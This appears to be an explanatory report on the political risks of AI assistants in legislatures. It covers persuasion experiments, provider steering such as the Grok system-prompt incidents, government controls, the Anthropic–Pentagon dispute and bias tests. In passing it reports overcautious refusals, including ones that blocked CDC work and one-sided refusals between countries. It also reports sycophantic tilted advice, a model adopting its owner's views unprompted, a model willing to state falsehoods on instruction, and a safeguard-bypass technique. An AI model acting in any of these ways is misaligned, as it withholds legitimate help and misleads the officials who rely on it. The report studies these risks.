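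In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four services. They proposed a budget, heard the assistant's comments, discussed it and made a final decision. The table shows the average change, in percentage points of the budget, for participants whose assistant leaned against their party.

| Service | Democrats with a conservative assistant | Republicans with a liberal assistant |
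|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

Some people would have revised their budgets anyway. When compared with the changes made by people who had the neutral assistant, four of these eight changes were clearly larger than chance would explain, and two more narrowly missed that threshold. The slanted assistants used much the same rhetorical techniques as the neutral one, but the conservative one emphasized safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal one emphasized equity and vulnerable residents. An aide who checked either assistant's answers for errors might find none.

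In another task, people learned about obscure topics such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. Most began by asking what the topic was, much as an aide would. The slanted assistants again moved people in both parties. On topics that liberals usually support, however, the neutral assistant also moved Democrats and Republicans to the left, and the liberal one had no additional effect. The neutral assistant evidently influenced people even though it had refused to take a side on 76% of the questions in a political quiz.

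### Assistants told to persuade

The largest experiments measured how far an assistant can shift people's opinions when it is told to persuade them. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) collected 76,977 responses from British adults, using 19 models and 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive unmodified model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinions by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation. An earlier version of GPT-4o moved them by under 9 points, and the researchers attributed the difference to post-training.

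A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original change remained.

Tailoring the argument to the person added less than a point, while supplying a lot of information helped much more. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. This is awkward for legislative offices, because they want briefings dense with facts.

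Conversation itself may matter less than these results suggest. Hackenburg and colleagues found conversation 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message, but *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

People's views on candidates are harder to change than their views on issues. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment from the 2024 US presidential election in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. That is still a surprisingly large change for a choice most of them had presumably made long before.

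Legislators' experience of political argument may not protect them from an assistant's slant, because being good at persuading people doesn't necessarily make someone hard to persuade. They now have access to an adviser that can out-argue most of their colleagues. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI was more persuasive than elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The people being persuaded were ordinary members of the public, so the result doesn't show how well debaters resist AI.

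### Assistants that nobody told to persuade

All of these slanted assistants had instructions to take a side. An aide using Copilot usually gets whatever mild slant remains from training, and the evidence that this sways users is much weaker.

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, had American voters discuss a policy issue with a model. On average, people moved 3.5 points towards the model's own measured position. That average combines models the researchers had told to argue one side with models given no such instruction. The models told to argue one side moved people by more than 10 points relative to the others. The models given no such instruction had no detectable effect, and the study was large enough to rule out even the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance to count as meaningful.

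This is the best reason to doubt that ordinary slant spreads to users. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) appears at first to contradict it. The researchers had 4,088 Americans talk about policy proposals with six popular models that had not been instructed to persuade them, and 44% of those who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views. The average changes resembled those in earlier deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and discusses the subject in small groups. The six models had very similar effects.

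The two results are compatible, because a person can change their mind without moving towards the assistant's politics. Someone who learns how ranked-choice voting works may come to like or dislike it for good reasons. Together, the studies suggest that an ordinary assistant does more to inform people than to move them towards its politics.

These experiments don't establish whether an assistant's slant would influence a legislature, however, because each person had only one conversation, while an aide may use the same assistant every day for years. Small effects could accumulate, or the aide could learn to recognize the assistant's slant and discount it. No experiment seems to have followed people for long enough to find out.

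### Warnings

A chamber could easily warn its staff about slant, but in most experiments warnings didn't help. Fisher and colleagues found that 54% of people with a slanted assistant recognized the slant, but they were influenced about as much as those who didn't. People who said they knew more about AI than average were affected a little less on some measures, which is weak support for training staff. Researchers in the newer Cornell study warned some participants before they wrote and others afterwards, but "nothing helped", the group's leader, Mor Naaman, told Scientific American (*AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*).

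Warnings don't make people edit more, either. Röttger and colleagues showed some writers a notice that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme, and made them acknowledge it twice, but they edited no more often than writers who saw no notice. Labels may not protect the eventual reader any better. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* describes an experiment that tested policy messages with an AI label, a human label or no label on about 1,500 Americans. It suggests that the labels didn't change how persuasive the messages were.

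One kind of warning, that a model is biased against the user's own party, has worked at least partly. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), GPT-4.1 tried to talk 2,144 Americans out of an economic belief that most economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. This warning, the strongest in the study, also showed OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from the other party. It reduced the change in belief by 28%, and people who saw it wrote more and argued back more. A warning about bias that didn't mention a party had a smaller effect.

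Even so, nearly three-quarters of the effect remained. In this experiment the model's arguments supported the economists' consensus, so the warning made people less willing to give up their mistaken views. If party leaders told their members that the assistant was biased against them, members might resist its slant and its accurate corrections about equally.

### From the public to legislators

No published experiment seems to have given legislators or their staff a slanted assistant and measured the effect. Researchers who tested civil servants found no sign that they defer more to algorithmic advice than to human advice, but that is a different question. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) is closer in subject, since it tested six models on real bills from the Romanian parliament, but it measured only the models' reasoning and involved no legislators. It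 argues that the main risk to legislators is the models' ignorance of the political context rather than a stable ideological bias.

Legislators are probably harder to sway than the public on the issues that define their parties, because they have heard the arguments before and face consequences for changing sides. Voters in the study by Aldahoul and colleagues were swayed less by the model's arguments against their own party. But those who followed the news or cared about politics were swayed as much as everyone else.

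Party discipline also helps offices catch some slant in drafts. A chief of staff will probably stop a speech that departs from the party's line on abortion. But many clauses and amendments deal with subjects on which the party has no line, such as food labelling or the rules for small ports. On these subjects, a legislator may know little more than the people who had to ask what covenant marriage was, and the drafting is often done by a junior aide who covers many subjects. Both are more likely to miss slant when they are rushed.

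Professional staff have more reason than paid volunteers to check a draft, because their employer's name is on it. Some will check carefully, but a staffer in Representative Luna's office evidently didn't check a summary containing the words "Claude responded:" before filing it.

The experiments therefore probably exaggerate what would happen on major partisan issues and are more accurate on minor ones. A chamber could test this guess by giving volunteer aides briefings from differently instructed assistants on an obscure bill and a famous one, then comparing the aides' recommendations before telling them what it had done.

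### The same push in every office

If an assistant shifts its users' views by only three points out of a hundred, the effect on one office hardly matters, since a single meeting with a lobbyist might shift them as much.

In a hypothetical chamber of 100 members, support for a bill forms a bell curve centred on 50, with a standard deviation of 25. Everyone above 50 votes yes, so the chamber splits evenly. If the assistant moves every member up by three points, about five members switch from no to yes, and the bill passes by roughly 55 to 45. If it moves half the members up and half down, two or three switch in each direction and the result stays about even. In general, when each of *n* offices shifts by the same amount in a random direction, the average position typically moves by only 1/√*n* of that amount. With 100 offices, three-point shifts typically move the average by only 0.3 points.

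Where parties vote as blocs, a common push would change fewer floor votes than this, though it could still affect free votes, committee work and which problems get a bill. Unlike random pushes, a common push would also tend to go in the same direction across subjects.

A shift shared by every office is also harder to notice. Colleagues object when a single office shifts, but when all the offices shift together, they still disagree with each other about as much as before, and nobody in the chamber has an obvious reason to suspect the assistant.

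It can be good for an assistant to push every office in the same direction. If every office learns that a popular tax cut won't pay for itself, the chamber will make better budgets than if half of them learn the opposite. The danger is on questions of value, or when the assistant has its facts wrong.

Assistants may push offices in different directions more often than they do in this example. In *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?*, Marsh (2026) tested how chatbots answer policy questions when an official mentions which minister the briefing is for. According to AlgorithmWatch, which published the work, changing the minister's name sometimes reversed the position a chatbot presented as based on the best available evidence. An office that tells its assistant whom the office works for may unintentionally prompt it to repeat that person's existing views.

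*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, a theoretical paper, models such sycophancy by assuming an AI that aims both to be accurate and to keep its user happy, and so tilts its advice towards what the user would like to believe. A sophisticated user can correct for the tilt but still learns less, because the advice depends less on the facts. A naive user mistakes the tilt for information and becomes more extreme. In this model, people who already know a subject get less tilted advice, so a member with no staff and little knowledge of the subject would get the most tilted advice.

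Such pushes would cancel out in the chamber's average but move the parties further apart. Hewitt and colleagues found a hint of this. Deliberative polls had brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, but conversations with the models did not. If AI also makes each member's statements sound more extreme than the member is, two offices that could have agreed on a compromise may never discover it.

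## What a provider can change, and what providers have done

In the experiments on slant, researchers biased an assistant with a few lines of hidden instructions. A provider can do the same to the assistant in every office of a chamber in one afternoon. It also has slower methods that are harder for outsiders to trace. The times in this table are rough, and the last column assumes a chamber big enough to bargain with the provider.

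| What the provider changes | Who can see the change | How soon it works | What a contract could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Its own staff | Months, with the next model | Ask for a description, but hardly more |
| Post-training | Its own staff; outsiders can only compare answers | Weeks or months | Forbid political steering, though a breach would be hard to prove |
| System prompt | Its own staff, unless it publishes the prompt | Minutes | Require disclosure, or let the chamber write it |
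| Refusals | Any user who gets one | Minutes for a separate filter, longer if post-training causes them | List tasks the assistant must accept |
| Search and sources | Users see the sources cited, but not those passed over | Minutes | Fix or publish the list of sources |
| Switch to a new model | Often nobody outside | The same day | Freeze one version until the chamber has tested the next |
| Withdrawal of service | Everyone | Hours | Require notice and a fallback, but not override a government |

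Training data gives a provider the least precise control over a model's answers. A model learns from so much text that nobody can predict how adding a think tank's archive would change its answers on farm subsidies. One model also serves millions of customers, so no parliament could negotiate over its contents. Post-training is easier to direct. If a company rewarded answers that were slightly more favorable to light regulation of AI, the training would make small changes to billions of numbers that no outsider can interpret.

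The system prompt is in plain language, so anyone who obtains it can judge it. *Don't Change My View* (2025), which tests a way to detect ideological steering from outside, reprints one that xAI used for its Grok 4 model. The prompt allowed Grok to answer a subjective political question in a non-partisan way even if the user demanded a partisan answer. That may be sensible on social media, but it would frustrate a staffer who needs a speech for one side of a debate. The prompt also told Grok not to mention its instructions unless the user explicitly asked. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) points out that people may attribute such behaviour to the model's character when it comes from a system prompt.

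Users can at least see refusals, as House staff do when they ask Copilot to attack a politician. But a provider may design its refusals for the general public and mistakenly block an institution's legitimate work. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A committee investigating terrorism or child abuse could easily have the same problem.

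### Grok's instructions in 2025

Most publicly known cases of political steering involve Grok, which also publicly answers questions on Elon Musk's social network, X. In February 2025, users found that its system prompt had briefly stopped it from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. xAI blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

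On 14 May somebody changed the prompt again, and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said the change was unauthorized and broke its rules, IT-Online reported. The company promised to publish its prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and have a team watch around the clock for bad answers, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

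If xAI's account is true, neither change was company policy, but each time someone at the company deliberately altered what Grok told people about politics. A legislature therefore has to trust a provider's internal controls as well as its intentions.

The July 2025 changes to Grok were company policy. Musk had complained that Grok was too "woke" and repeated what the established media said. xAI told it to assume that some media information was biased, and Fortune (2025) reported that Grok then told a user, citing the conservative Heritage Foundation, that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental". xAI also instructed Grok to be politically incorrect. After Grok praised Adolf Hitler on 8 July, xAI backtracked.

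The New York Times measured the effect of these instructions by asking Grok 41 questions from a University of Chicago survey organization under successive system prompts, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). So a few sentences shifted the model's politics within days, but the company couldn't control the direction very well. The Decoder notes that changes often followed Musk's complaints.

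That month, Grok 4 also sometimes searched for Musk's posts when people asked about political controversies, then agreed with them, although nobody had asked for his opinion. *Grok 4 Cited Elon Musk to Answer Political Questions* reports that users traced the behaviour to either training or hidden instructions, and that xAI quietly removed it with a new system prompt. xAI explained that the model could identify xAI as its developer and searched for the company's view in order to match it. On 15 July, xAI added an instruction that Grok's answers must not stem from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

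If the explanation is right, a model inferred which side it was supposed to favor without being told. That accident would be more worrying for legislators than the deliberate changes.

These incidents matter to legislatures because some congressional offices already use Grok.

### Instructions from governments

Governments also tell providers what their models may say. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". Under a technical standard from 2024, a provider must keep two banks of at least 500 test questions each, one of questions its model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The second limit prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses everything political, and it also makes the censorship harder to notice.

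A model can keep these refusals when its developer releases it for download, but anyone with the files can retrain it. In 2025, the American search company Perplexity retrained a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to answer questions on subjects that China censors. A chamber that uses DeepSeek's own app cannot retrain the model.

The US government has used its buying power instead. In July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order that tells agencies to buy only models that meet its principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. It gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into contracts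 and to collect documents from vendors, including their usage policies and descriptions of their models.

The two governments' demands differ greatly. The American order lets companies sell whatever they like to everyone else, and a vendor can meet much of it through disclosure. Congress might well copy the disclosure requirements. But the order also lets the executive decide what counts as neutral, and it labels only one side's ideas as dogma.

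The order doesn't cover Congress, but Congress uses models from the same companies. If a provider trains a single model to satisfy its largest government customer, the congressional offices that are supposed to oversee the president will also be using a model trained to fit the president's idea of neutrality. No published test seems to show that this has happened.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

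A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon provides the best public evidence of what a provider can do to a model it has already delivered. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced that the company was a supply-chain risk. In a memo, the Pentagon argued that Anthropic might disable the model or alter its behaviour during a military operation.

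Anthropic went to two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views. According to the order, the Pentagon uses a special version of the software called Claude Gov. After delivering a finished model, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users type. To change anything, it has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before use. Anthropic's two restrictions were only written terms, which it had no technical means of enforcing.

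In court the government backed away from its claim about secret access. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody can inspect, and argued instead that it couldn't trust the company.

A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the government under the other law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it from doing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In the majority's view, a company can be a supply-chain risk without any bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had written the law to stop deliberate subversion by deceptive means. CCIA, a technology trade association, objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*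 (2026) that the court had confused open licence terms with hostile acts.

The rulings conflict less about the technology than they seem to, because Anthropic can't access a model it has delivered to the Pentagon but decides how to train the next one. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

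Legislatures have more reason than the Pentagon had to fear that a provider could change or interfere with a model in use. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that monitor activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. An office with an ordinary subscription to any assistant gets whatever model and system prompt the provider is running that day. A large chamber could ask for something closer to the Pentagon's arrangement, with a fixed model on separate machines and a test before each replacement. Testing would delay improvements, and the chamber would still have to find any slant already in the model when it was delivered.

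In a memo printed by 404 Media, the Senate promises to protect the data that staff type into Copilot Chat, but it doesn't say who may change the answers.

### Why the Senate's list omits Claude

The Senate approved Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT in March 2026, within weeks of Trump's order against Anthropic. The order may have influenced the choice, since agencies were quickly dropping Claude and an official choosing software that month would have had an obvious reason to avoid it. The government's personnel office blocked Claude at once, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week.

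But the order was addressed to federal agencies, not Congress, and the House continued to allow Claude. The memo gives no reasons for its choices, and the Senate office responsible didn't answer FedScoop's questions. The Senate had allowed earlier tools from the same three companies in 2023, long before the dispute, and that probably explains most of the list. The dispute may have discouraged the Senate from adding a fourth company, but nobody has produced evidence that it did.

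The episode does show that a legislature that buys its AI assistant through the executive gives the executive a chance to switch it off. In August 2025 Anthropic and the General Services Administration, the executive's purchasing agency, announced a deal to supply Claude to all three branches of government. On the day Trump gave his order, the agency suspended Anthropic's models on its own AI platform.

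### Nearly three weeks without Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order also covered the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. Its other models kept running.

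The government's letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that officials seemed worried about a technique for bypassing Fable's safeguards. In a demonstration that the company had reviewed, the technique revealed a few minor software flaws. All were already known, and other public models could also find them. Anthropic obeyed the order but called it unjustified. Stanciuc's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (2026) described the order as a reversal of American policy.

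The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access began to return the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

Nearly everyone who works in a parliament outside the United States is a foreign national, so any office there that relied on Fable 5 would have lost it overnight. No contract could have prevented this, because Anthropic had to obey its own government first, but a good one might have guaranteed an automatic switch to an older model. An older Claude was still available, so the practical damage to legislative work was probably small, and there are no reports of a parliament having to stop work.

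The next such order could be worse for foreign legislatures because providers will be better prepared for it. Americans lost access to Fable 5 too, which must have made the ban hard to maintain. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need controls that check AI users' nationality. Once such controls exist, Washington could cut off a foreign parliament without cutting off Americans, perhaps during a trade dispute. A parliament can protect itself by keeping a capable model on its own computers.

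### Regulating one's own supplier

Legislators write the laws that govern the companies behind their assistants. The Washington Post reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren, who has proposed stricter laws for technology companies, looks up demographic information with ChatGPT. That seems harmless, but it would be riskier for a committee to ask ChatGPT which witnesses to call on a bill about OpenAI's liability, or what to ask Sam Altman when he appears. One House subcommittee has already used AI for both tasks, though nobody has said the hearing was about AI.

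A provider could use this position to steer the advice it gives, though no public evidence shows that any provider has done so on a bill about itself. It could also learn what its regulators are planning. Anthropic requires customers of Fable to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to defeat the safeguards. Contracts normally limit what a company may do with such data, but a staffer drafting an AI bill on a personal account would leave a copy with one of the companies the bill targets.

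The third gain is goodwill. Several developers have offered assistants to federal agencies for a dollar or less per year. FedScoop couldn't determine whether Congress gets similar terms. OpenAI and Google didn't answer its questions about their agreements with the Senate, and Microsoft declined to comment. Aubrey Wilson of POPVOX Foundation told FedScoop that neither chamber publishes a list of approved tools or the requirements for approval. Voters therefore can't check whether their representatives are getting a gift from a company they regulate, or whether the contract forbids steering.

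Tests of whether models favour their makers are scarce. DarkBench, a 2025 collection of 660 prompts designed to expose manipulative behaviour, included some that gave a model the chance to promote its developer's products, and found that some models did favour them. Tests of whether assistants share their makers' positions on AI laws, rather than favour their products, are even scarcer. Researchers could easily run one by asking every major model to assess the same amendments, including some that would help one provider at another's expense, and checking whether each model favoured its own maker.

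In February 2025, someone instructed Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company, not to name Musk as a spreader of misinformation, presumably because it had been doing so. By July, the next model was looking up his opinions and adopting them. Training doesn't seem to make a model favor its maker automatically, but a model can start to do so without anyone ordering it.

### Would anyone notice?

Defenders of the providers say that a company caught steering a legislature would lose government customers everywhere and probably face new laws written by the legislators it had tried to manipulate. They add that providers have little need to take that risk because they can lobby openly, as technology companies do on a large scale.

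The argument works only if the company expects to be caught and punished. Suppose steering was certain to kill a bill, saving the provider a billion dollars, and had one chance in ten of being discovered. The penalty would have to exceed ten billion dollars to deter it. In practice, slightly slanted advice would have perhaps one chance in twenty of changing the outcome, so a penalty above half a billion dollars would be enough. For most companies, steering on most bills seems not to be worth the risk.

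The punishment may be milder than the argument assumes. xAI is the only company that the public has repeatedly caught changing its model's politics, and it is not ruined. On 14 July 2025, six days after Grok praised Hitler, the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. Little more than a year later, Microsoft added Grok to Copilot. Customers may have forgiven xAI more than they would forgive Microsoft or Google, because xAI had never advertised Grok as a bland neutral assistant.

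The cruder a change is, the more likely people are to discover it. Grok's users noticed the 2025 changes quickly because its answers were public and some were bizarre. People outside a legislator's office don't normally see what its assistant writes. After a subtle change, each staffer would still get a reasonable-looking answer, and no one would have the old answer to compare it with.

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) shows how much comparing versions of a model can depend on luck. The researcher had recorded conversations about abortion with Grok 3 in February 2026 and repeated them with Grok 4.3 in July. The newer model took positions earlier in the conversation, answered conservatively more often and expressed noticeably different views. The average alone would have shown no change if refusals were counted as neutral. The researcher couldn't tell whether xAI had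 intended the change, and couldn't collect more data from Grok 3, which was no longer available. A company that did steer its model could also claim the change was accidental, and that would be hard to disprove.

With a saved record, large changes are easy to find. If an update raised the share of answers favouring one side from 50% to 80%, a tester would need about 40 answers from each version for an 80% chance of detecting it. A rise from 50% to 55% would take about 1,600 from each. Either test would be easy to run, since a program can ask the questions. Choosing the questions is harder. A general survey like the Times's 41 questions could detect a shift to the right, but would almost certainly miss slightly more doubtful answers about one clause on AI liability.

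If a provider deliberately steered its model, somebody inside the company would probably know and might tell outsiders. That may be the best protection a legislature has at present, but it fails when one person makes the change alone or nobody intends it. A chamber could also check for changes by asking its assistant the same few thousand questions every week, including many about the regulation of AI companies, and keeping the answers. It would have to keep the questions secret and send them from ordinary staff accounts, because a provider that recognized the test could make sure its model passed.

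## How one assistant should serve opposed parties

Even a provider that never steered its model would have to decide what the assistant does when a bill's sponsor and its chief opponent both ask for help. The assistant could refuse both. It could write for both as well as it can, with or without telling each office where its case is weak. Or the chamber could let each party have its own assistant. Bill drafters, civil servants and lawyers have long worked for rival politicians, and their professional rules already cover much of this.

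### Turning both sides away

The House's Copilot refuses to criticize Democrats or Republicans. It told one staffer that it can't "create content that criticizes or condemns political parties, politicians, or political groups", according to The Washington Post.

There is a decent case for refusal. Taxpayers pay for the licences, and the House already forbids members to campaign with official resources. Everyone can understand the rule, and no member can complain that the House's own software wrote a colleague's insult. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) compares eight ways to approximate neutrality and rates refusal as safe, clear and fair, but poor at giving users help or control.

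Its fairness is doubtful in a legislature, though, because criticizing the government is a large part of an opposition's job. A governing party can praise its own bill without naming its opponents, so the same refusal hurts the opposition more. Fisher and colleagues argue more generally that taking no position favours whichever side is already stronger.

Staff can also use other assistants, so if the official one refuses to write an attack, another will probably write it. A former senior Republican aide told the Post that his office paid for ChatGPT and Claude and let its staff use both without restriction.

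Refusals are worst when only one side gets them. *Poli-Bias* (2026) gave models legally equivalent scenarios about international conflicts and changed only the countries involved. Two versions of Qwen3.5, a Chinese model, rejected the premise for just one of the countries in 22.3% and 14.2% of the pairs. The other models did so in at most 2.8%. A foreign affairs committee using either version could easily get help with a complaint against one country but find that the model disputes the same complaint against another.

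### Writing for both as well as possible

The House's drafting lawyers work for every member, and the law requires them to stay impartial on policy. They will write a bill for one office and help another office write an amendment to remove its main provisions. They check that the text does what the member wants and leave the policy debate to the members.

An assistant that worked this way would leave political judgment to elected legislators. It would also give an independent with no party staff the same help it gives a committee chair. It needn't sound the same to everyone. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* describes settings that change ChatGPT's tone and framing but not its facts, and a member could reasonably expect the same.

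It is harder to be impartial when writing a speech than a clause, however, because a speech is meant to persuade. Since early 2024, Anthropic has trained Claude on a list of character traits, which the company published in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). One trait is that Claude doesn't generate rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views". The company also wants Claude to make the best case for most viewpoints when asked. A good floor speech makes the best case for its side and might be accused of unduly altering people's views, so how Claude handles a request for one depends a lot on how it interprets "unduly".

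Lawyers do write to persuade, and their rules are stricter. American lawyers may not represent both sides of a lawsuit, even if both clients consent, because nobody can be loyal to both or keep each side's secrets from the other. But English barristers from the same chambers routinely oppose each other in court. They share a building and clerks, but each works alone and keeps separate files. A model that helps two offices in separate conversations is more like two such barristers than like one lawyer with two clients, as long as no information passes between the conversations.

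### Warning each side about its own case

British civil servants work for whichever party governs. They are supposed to tell a minister privately if a plan won't work, then help carry it out if it is lawful and the minister insists. An assistant could do something similar by writing a legislator's speech and adding a separate note on its weakest points.

Even in purely partisan terms, the member gains when the assistant raises the best objection before the debate, because the office still has time to fix the clause or prepare a reply. The member doesn't have to disclose the objection to the chamber. American lawyers must tell a court about binding precedents against them that the other side has missed, but legislators have no such duty, so the office can decide what to do with the warning.

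The assistant should keep the warning out of the speech itself. On Anthropic's own app, Claude Fable 5.1 was more likely than any other recent Claude model to acknowledge opposing views, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. That suits a voter who is making up her mind, but a staffer writing a three-minute floor speech will have to delete the caveats.

Warnings can be slanted too. If an assistant raised four problems with every tax cut and one with every tax rise, it would favour one party while appearing to help both. Staff would also soon stop reading the warnings if there were too many.

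### An assistant for each party

Parties already employ their own researchers and speechwriters, and nobody expects them to help the other side. A party with its own assistant could write the system prompt, keep its plans private and know which way the answers lean. It wouldn't need to train a model, because customers who build on Claude may configure it to reflect their own values if they follow Anthropic's usage policy. Anthropic's rules on even-handedness cover its own apps.

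Fisher and colleagues use the term *reflective neutrality* for giving each user a system that shares that user's bias. They rate it high on usefulness and user control but low on fairness and safety.

In a legislature it would also move power from the provider to the party leadership. Whips who controlled the system prompt could make the assistant refuse to help members amend the party's own bill. Independents and small parties would need someone to pay for their assistants. A party might also instruct its assistant to repeat falsehoods, and current models don't always resist. The system card for Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 is more willing than recent Claude models to state a known falsehood if a system prompt tells it to and the lie seems fairly harmless.

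A shared assistant should probably default to writing the strongest honest text for whoever asks and adding a short private warning. Parties could add their own instructions, provided that members can switch them off. The assistant would then refuse only what it should refuse from anyone, such as requests to fabricate quotations.

### Testing with paired requests

This default is fair only if the assistant really does serve both sides equally well. Testers can check by sending it the same task from opposed political sides. Anthropic's evaluation from November 2025 is the best-documented example of such a paired-request test, and it works like this:

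1. The testers choose topics and kinds of task. Anthropic used 150 topics and nine kinds of task, including persuasive essays, stories, jokes and assessments of evidence, for a total of 1,350 pairs.
2. They write two requests for each pair that differ only in political side, such as one about Democratic health policy and one about Republican health policy.
3. The model answers each request separately.
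4. A second model, the grader, reads the answers. It judges whether they match in depth, engagement and strength of evidence (even-handedness), whether each one includes counterarguments or caveats (opposing perspectives), and whether the model declined to help (refusal).
5. The testers average the grades over all the pairs, then have other models grade a sample again to see whether the choice of grader matters.

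Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score for even-handedness.

| Model, November 2025 | Even-handedness | Opposing perspectives | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | – | – |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | – | – |
| Llama 4 | 66% | 31% | 9% |

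Anthropic ran the test on its own models and had one of them do the grading, which is an obvious reason for suspicion. It also gave Claude a system prompt with instructions on even-handedness, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt. But Gemini scored slightly higher than Claude, and when GPT-5 did the grading, it agreed with Claude on 92% of the sampled pairs. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time.

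Graders can agree and still miss a bad answer. In a follow-up, Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes GPT-5 passing some pairs in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. With an answer like that, a legislative aide who asked for a speech against a bill might get a polite summary of the debate.

Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% in September 2026, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, and refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The gain came from treating the two sides more equally in humorous stories and in requests to persuade the user. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described the model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5.

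A score of 98.3% corresponds to about two dozen uneven pairs out of 1,350. It doesn't show which side got worse answers, which legislators would want to know. *Clash of Languages* (2026) measures this by rating the refusals and hedging in each answer, then subtracting the "pro" side's rating from the "con" side's, so a positive gap means that opponents of a proposal got worse service. It also found that a model's neutrality shifts with the language of the request. Anthropic's test mostly covers American politics, so it offers little reassurance to the European Parliament, where members who disagree often write in different languages.

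OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test for political bias with about 500 questions. Each of 100 topics has five questions, which range from liberal and emotionally charged through neutral to conservative and emotionally charged. GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than the other, and refusing without good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and GPT-5's scores were about 30% lower than its predecessors'.

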